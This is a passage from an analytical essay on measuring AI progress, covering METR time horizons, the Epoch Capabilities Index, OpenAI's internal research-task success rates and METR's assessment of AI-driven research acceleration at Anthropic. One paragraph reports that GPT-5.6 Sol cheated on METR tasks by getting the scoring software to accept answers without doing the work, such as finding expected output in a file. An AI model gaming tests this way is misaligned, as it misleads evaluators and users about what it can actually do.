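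More sophisticated measures don't solve the problem. In chess, a given difference in Elo rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning. Researchers can rate models similarly by treating each test question as an opponent. A given gain in rating then always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, but Lewis points out that nobody knows how those odds relate to being good at mathematics. An index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, has to assume a particular curve linking ability to scores, and that assumption determines the size of the steps on its scale. Test designers also write new questions to distinguish the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

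Lewis is right about this, but many useful claims don't need equal intervals. Some quantities have their own units. If Astra takes half as many actions as the median person, that is a real ratio, though of actions rather than intelligence. An employer mostly wants to know whether a system can do a particular job reliably and at what price, which is a question about a threshold. Lewis also accepts that people can sometimes rank differences by size without measuring them exactly. For example, almost anyone would agree that going from barely playing the games to beating the median person on 96% of levels is a bigger change than going from 98.4% to 99.9%.

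In another respect his argument may not go far enough. He thinks that scores can usually rank models, and they can if different tests mostly agree. But a ranking from one test may not hold for another, even within one trade. In Partly's test, Fable 5.2 was the best general model at identifying cars but scored only 50% at finding the right part, against 63% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 62% for Astra.

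Lewis recommends asking specific questions and using figures that matter in themselves, such as security incidents or what customers will pay for a better model. Prices depend on competition as well as ability, but they are at least measured in a constant unit. The persistence claim is also easier to test when stated this way. Nobody has the scale needed to test "AI is only halfway to human intelligence," but testing "no AI system will run a repair shop's parts desk without supervision before 2029" doesn't require one.

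## How much work AI can do without help

Working hours are one of the few constant units used to measure what AI can do. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, while the best models of late 2026 reach about a working week. But on real work inside AI companies, agents still reliably complete only tasks that would take a person minutes.

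The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though people sometimes misread it as how long a model can keep running. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in twenty minutes. It also can't do half of all the jobs that take people 16 hours, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research. Longer tasks aren't always harder, either. Watching a training run for eight hours may well be easier than finding a subtle bug in one hour.

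### From timed tasks to a curve

METR uses a set of tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on some of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and software scores the results. This gives each task a measured or estimated human time and a success rate for the agent.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. Its equation is

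p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is 1, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%.

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more at 50%, and at about 3.1 hours at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (16 / 3.1)^k has to equal 4, which makes k about 0.85. The equation then gives the other rows of this table:

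| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

The rows at either end are the least certain because they depend more on the shape of the curve than on nearby measurements. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours instead of 3.1. That small change would raise the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time from about four minutes to nearly ten.

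Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it can't show whether a model is reliable. A practical reason for using 50% is that the middle of the curve takes the least data to estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require hundreds of tasks with hardly any faulty ones, because no model can score 99% on a test in which 2% of the tasks are broken. But Marcus is right that the 50% figure doesn't show users whether they can rely on a model. A 50% success rate can save a lot of work if a person can see at once that an attempt has failed, but it may save none if the only way to find a mistake is to redo the task.

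The two horizons can also differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record at the time, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as for older models. A model can therefore get much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

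### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The best models were also beginning to solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to judge the limits of the models' abilities. By early April, its best estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

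The curve's arithmetic makes this problem worse. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and METR has ten tasks that take a person 16 hours. Each row below adds one more success on those ten tasks.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon from the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 30 hours |
| 70% | 91 hours |
| 80% | About 1,800 hours |

Going from seven successes to eight multiplies the horizon by 20, even though the model has improved only slightly. The curve is now so flat that it crosses 50% far beyond any task in the test.

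Cheating had a similar effect on METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model cheats when it gets the scoring software to accept an answer without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected output in a file. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The lower one may understate Sol's skill, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The higher one counts work that no employer would accept, so 11 hours is the better guide to what a user would get.

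The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed of progress. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new set better, but the margin of error for its 165-day estimate included 131 days.

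Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The small sample is a weakness, but it affects the horizons more than the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which is possible because METR relies most on estimates for its longest tasks.

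Errors can also make a horizon too short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Such projects would take a person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than a simple reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. Both tasks were unusually well specified, and a compiler is especially easy to test, because anyone can compile existing programs with it and see whether they run. These examples show that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the instructions are complete and every mistake is easy to find.

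### Work that software can't score

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that take people much longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing figures from the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, that length grows about tenfold in a year.

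METR also gave the models work that depends on judgment. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

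AI models are getting better at designing tests of AI. METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the best designs a year earlier were clearly below it. Evidently, a design can come close to METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use. A test has to measure something worth knowing and be hard enough for the next model without being unfair. Software can check that a test runs, but its value is a matter of opinion among experts in the field.

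This weakness matters because choosing what to test is a large part of research. Where software can't score a model's attempts, developers can train it on experts' opinions instead, but experts are slow and often disagree. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones.

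The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, which gives models a goal that software can score but lets them choose how to reach it. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that people now need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

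METR had six models try to improve on a competition record set in March 2026, allowing each run up to $10,000 for computing and running the agent. It then estimated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than a person for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could go into the project, but that many were not very original.

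These results suggest that open-ended research is difficult for agents even when their work can be scored exactly. They are tentative because the estimate of human cost is based partly on interviews with only two contributors, and the test predates the newest models. The starting point was also hard to beat, since volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

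OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at research tasks that its staff gave them. These were tasks the staff wanted done, whereas METR chooses the tasks for its own tests. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

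The rate depends heavily on the type of work. These figures come from accounts of the report in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and on the Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
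| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

Programming comes last even though models do very well on programming benchmarks. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, but the software that runs OpenAI's models has to fit into a very large existing system, and a mistake in it may not show up until many people are using it. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, can take hours without requiring many difficult decisions.

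The two success rates for each month also allow a rough estimate of a time horizon on OpenAI's real work. If 2.8 hours stands for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, METR's type of curve gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the pattern is still informative. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. OpenAI's progress this year would therefore have seemed rapid to someone who can tolerate frequent failures, but very small to someone who needs an agent to be right four times out of five.

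OpenAI's researchers evidently tolerate frequent failures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once. A researcher who gives four agents a three-hour task each can expect nearly two successes, but someone has to check which agents succeeded. That can take a long time, because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need substantial correction. The median researcher's agents also cost about $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

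OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so an agent that completes about a third of half-day tasks could meet it, though few managers would accept that success rate from a human intern.

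Most of the important ideas still come from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all sure this advantage would last long.

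Epoch AI also tried models on real work and found that none met the standard it would expect of an employee. This is harder than passing a test, because an employee usually has to work out what the person asking really needs, notice when something doesn't make sense, and hand over work a colleague can use without redoing it.

### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published similar figures when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. Naam used both companies' figures to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which was about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own data imply because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

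Naam compared these lengths with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. METR had not measured all of the latest models, so he used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies predictions of roughly nine and six hours. He concludes that the popular charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

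The size of the gap depends partly on Naam's method. The predicted horizons are extrapolations, and an error of five index points would double or halve them. He also made the comparison at 80%, where AI does worst on real work. If the working week in METR's update is its usual 50% horizon, the gap between it and the rough 50% estimate for OpenAI above is about 18-fold. That is smaller than 33-fold but still very large, so his main point still holds.

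### What could explain the gap

METR and the companies time different kinds of people. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but an expert in the particular field can often do it much faster. Naam reports estimates that experts are up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR lists as ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher only one. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold, and the gap at Google from 41-fold to about fourfold. Different timing may therefore account for most of the gap, though Naam is right that it can't account for all of it.

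Unclear instructions probably explain some of the remaining gap. A benchmark task comes with a full description and a clear definition of success, whereas a busy researcher may type one vague sentence. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for unclear instructions, so they can't explain the gap that remains there, but they could explain part of the gap at Google. Whether to make this allowance is debatable, because a good colleague would ask what a vague request means, and knowing when to ask is part of being able to work alone.

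METR's tasks also differ from real ones in ways that METR listed and Witkin quotes. Software can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. These differences probably make the tasks easier than ordinary work.

Staff at the companies choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices could bias the figures in either direction. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if staff started giving them harder work, and overstates it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Selection may also distort the results for very short tasks. If a job takes five minutes to do and three to describe, a researcher has little reason to delegate it, so the short tasks that agents receive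 may be unusual.

The last difference is what counts as success. METR's software checks whether the agent's work passes a test. A researcher at OpenAI may also want code that colleagues can understand and that won't break something else later, and an agent can pass every test without producing that. Tests can also reject solutions that a person would accept, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified found. Such faults make agents look worse on benchmarks than they are, so correcting them would widen the gap.

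### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their articles' titles suggest. Naam accepts that METR's charts may be "narrowly correct" as measurements of a benchmark, and he credits METR for trying to improve its tests. Marcus calls Claude Code a real advance and says Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models. METR has warned about unrealistic tasks and noisy estimates, and its November update covers some of the judgment that its earlier tasks left out. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI itself reports worse results on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Both sides therefore accept that AI has improved very quickly at long software tasks with checkable results, and that it does worse on everyday research and on work that needs judgment.

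They disagree about how long the gap between real work and benchmark tasks will last. If the 80% horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 33-fold in about a year and a half. Agents would then do as well on OpenAI's real tasks as Naam's rule of thumb predicts they do on benchmark tasks today. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October.

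Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether agents at Anthropic do better on ordinary work than those at OpenAI and Google.

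## Whether progress is speeding up

Progress can be fast without speeding up. If the best model gains 15 points on some index every year, AI is improving at a steady rate. Progress has sped up only if a later year brings a larger gain than an earlier one. What counts as speeding up also depends on the measure. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by more hours each year than the year before, but researchers usually call this steady exponential growth. They speak of acceleration only when the doubling time gets shorter.

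The rate of progress can also rise once and stay at its new level, as it might if every researcher got a better tool in the same year. In Good's feedback loop, the rate keeps rising because each improvement helps produce the next. There is now fairly good evidence that the rate has risen once, but much less that it is continuing to rise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using an equation much like the one for time horizons:

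s / (1 − s) = e^(a(C − D))

Here, s is a model's score on a benchmark, as a share of the maximum. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores of many models. It rescales the values of C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope a of 0.2, a model at 130 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 88%, one at 160 scores 98% and one at 170 scores 99.8%. The last two scores are so close that comparing those models requires harder benchmarks. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if enough other models took both benchmarks.

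Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the ECI compares models with each other, not with people. It also finds that Claude models do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general ECI. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore change which company appears to be ahead, and possibly how fast it appears to be progressing.

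Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb that five points double the time horizon, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update. Epoch AI later estimated, using data up to 1 September 2026, that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows that progress sped up in 2024, but it doesn't show a further speed-up among models released by 1 September 2026.

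| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent continuing acceleration in the last column depends on which models are in the table. Without GPT-5, the rate from o1 to Astra is 14 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period. People can usually support a claim that progress is speeding up, or that it isn't, by choosing which two models to compare.

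Epoch AI has also tested for acceleration on four measures by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking which best predicted data not used in the fitting. This is a better test than checking which curve fits the past data best, because a flexible enough curve can fit almost any data. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, while the fourth showed none. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

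AI systems doing research probably had little to do with that acceleration. As Lee notes, o1 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 40 minutes, and the agents of the time were poor. The more likely cause is that developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. A new method can raise the rate of progress for years without any feedback loop, so a second rise would not by itself prove that the loop had started.

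### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a second rise comes from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined data that Anthropic doesn't publish, and reported their conclusions on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code, spending on running agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

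METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that the confidence interval doesn't include all the uncertainty, because the estimate varies more widely under other choices of method.

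METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had expected slower improvement, since research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

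Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

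Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's figures from the spring fit that view. Its models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

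Inconsistent dating of unreleased models can also make progress look faster than it is. If someone dates a new model by the end of its training and an old one by its release, perhaps two months after its training ended, twelve months of progress appear to take ten and the rate looks 20% higher. This mistake could inflate an estimate of 1.9 but could not account for most of it.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which described AI's help as considerable but short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public version would probably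 have imagined a figure well below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Training compute and the estimate of 80%

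METR, which had the figures to check, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has used more and more training compute for years, which presumably explains much of the improvement both before and after October 2025. But steady growth in compute can only help to explain steady progress. Compute would have had to start growing faster to explain why the rate roughly doubled.

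Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one reason for Mythos Preview's good results was an unusually large increase in compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it might have been about five times as large. In that case, Anthropic would have brought some future progress forward and could not have kept up that rate for long. METR's finding makes this a poor explanation of the whole year's progress, though it may still explain that one model's results.

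METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not the share of research that AI does. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the same 80% applied at the ends of METR's range, progress would be 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

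The published case that AI played a large role relies mainly on ruling out training compute as the explanation and on staff interviews and surveys, which are consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. Anthropic may also have improved its data, hired good researchers or found better training methods in the same months. METR saw figures on headcount and on who had contributed what, but readers can't see how it weighed them, so the 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess.

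METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of what might hold back further progress. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a sensible reason if AI really is speeding up research, but it also means the public is likely to see less of the evidence as it gets stronger.

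Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had an interest in looking impressive, but its own published estimates were lower than METR's. According to Scripps News, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check METR's conclusions, but there is no sign that Anthropic dictated them.

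### Other explanations

In April, Lee thought the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact. Todd also considered this possible and proposed a test. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead as it seemed, it should have had a time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would have been six months of progress in two. METR later measured about 3.1 hours, roughly one doubling less. Since doublings were about four months apart, Mythos Preview represented roughly two months of progress in two months, which put it on trend by this measure.

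Chance is a much weaker explanation for a whole year of faster progress than for a single model's result. If METR's method is sound and the AECI measures progress well, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 rules out an unchanged rate.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, which probably accounts for some of the speed-up but not most of it. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. A company that starts 10 points behind a frontier rising by 14 points a year, and draws level in a year, gains 24 points, about 1.7 times as many as the frontier. It may do so partly by adopting methods that its competitors have already found. But 10 points is more than eight months of progress at the frontier, and Anthropic is unlikely to have been that far behind, because Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for METR's time horizon when it came out in November 2025.

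METR also notes that it might be overestimating the acceleration if growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If Anthropic's normal growth rate was 20% higher than its record in those years suggests, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

If AI helped every large developer as much as METR thinks it helped Anthropic, progress at the frontier should have sped up too. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year shows no such change up to September. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than other companies, or the effect may not yet have reached the models that companies release. The estimate is still a reason to suspect that part of Anthropic's acceleration has a cause specific to Anthropic.

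METR also warns that the AECI consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. This is a serious weakness in a measure of overall ability, but it doesn't by itself make progress appear to speed up. If the index had always exaggerated progress by the same proportion, the ratio of the new rate to the old one would still be right. The ratio would be too high if developers had focused more on checkable tasks over time, as they have since reinforcement learning became a larger part of training. OpenAI's figures from real research fit that explanation, because the tasks its agents could complete four times out of five barely got longer between March and October. However, METR also saw signs that the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in what models can achieve outside tests.

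Perhaps the most ordinary explanation is that the company put more into its research. If a laboratory hires twice as many researchers and gives them twice as many chips for experiments, it will probably make progress faster even without help from AI. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute. AI's contribution is also hard to separate from that of money, because running agents uses a lot of expensive chips. Using AI to speed up research is therefore much like hiring more people, and at some point a company may not be able to afford more of it.

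### One worker and the whole company

People at Anthropic report far larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

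Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, defines a fourfold productivity gain in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is about an earlier claim. AI makes staff four times as productive if Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance and instead have every technical employee get through four hours' work in each hour. The faster pace has to apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. By this definition, a twelvefold gain would mean that AI was worth as much to the company as having those employees do a year's work every month. Redwood Research thought that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

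People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating. In May, METR (2026) raised this problem about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and also criticised its sample size and question wording.

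A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but such experiments have become difficult to run. METR (2026) started a larger one in August 2025 and concluded that its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers chose not to take part as they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers are the ones who gain most, leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed which developers signed up.

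Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up tasks may not show how much value it adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked how much more *value* they created with AI, because AI also changes which tasks people do. In one of its examples, a researcher has AI build an interactive dashboard to look at some data. Suppose the dashboard takes one hour with AI and would have taken 20 without it, but the researcher thinks it is worth only two hours' work. AI has then made the task 20 times as fast but the researcher's hour only twice as valuable.

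Anthropic says its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can achieve. He assumes the code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

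A simple version of the calculation treats research as a product of code and other work, and gives code a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then multiplies research by 8^(1/3), which is 2. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is only fourfold and the gain falls to about 1.6. If the weight is one tenth and the new code needs no extra lines, the gain is 1.2. The result depends much more on these assumptions than on the number of lines.

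A company also gains less than its workers do, because they compete for the same chips and sometimes duplicate each other's work, and someone has to decide which new results to put into the next model. Most staff could therefore be several times as productive while the company's models improve less than twice as fast.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

The gap between workers' gains and the company's speed-up matters because the feedback loop speeds up by itself only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. For a given speed-up of the company, very large gains for workers make this less likely, because they would mean that Anthropic added an enormous amount of effective labour and got little extra progress from it. The table shows the r that would follow if AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, using the average estimate from Chan and colleagues of how quickly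 improvements get harder (β = 1.01).

| True average gain per worker | Returns to research effort (r) |
|---|---|
| 12 times | 0.2 |
| 4 times | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 0.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 |

These figures are rough and probably too low, because they count only the extra labour. In a real feedback loop, better software also reduces the computing power that experiments and training runs need, which Forethought considers a plausible way to get around a shortage of chips. Still, the table suggests that the 12-fold figure, if accurate, would mainly show how much other factors limit the company's progress, and that people are wrong to cite it as evidence of a coming explosion.

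Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August under human supervision, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may contain errors that a person would have noticed. Even if the ratings are right, Amdahl's law implies that having AI do 26% of the work instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 times would therefore have to come partly from AI's help with the work that people still lead. This agrees with what staff told METR about AI mainly assisting them and making few contributions entirely on its own.

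Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the curve assumed. If Claude's share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, its average pace from 1% in March to 26% in August, it reaches 51% in January 2027 and 100% in November. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches about 92% in January. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining work is much harder to automate, as METR's tests of research judgement suggest it might be.

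METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or chips that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view. It sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. Mowshowitz is much more certain, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

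It would be a mistake to base that extrapolation on how the published estimates have changed. Within about six weeks, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9. All three numbers estimate roughly the same change since 2025, and the last is higher because METR had more models to include, so the increase doesn't show that the rate itself is climbing quickly.

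## How earlier forecasts of AI have fared

AI has improved more slowly than some forecasters expected and faster than others did. Prominent people in the field have often been years or decades too early in predicting the end of whole occupations. Panels of forecasters who had to give exact numbers have more often underestimated progress, at least in AI's test scores.

### Forecasts that came too early

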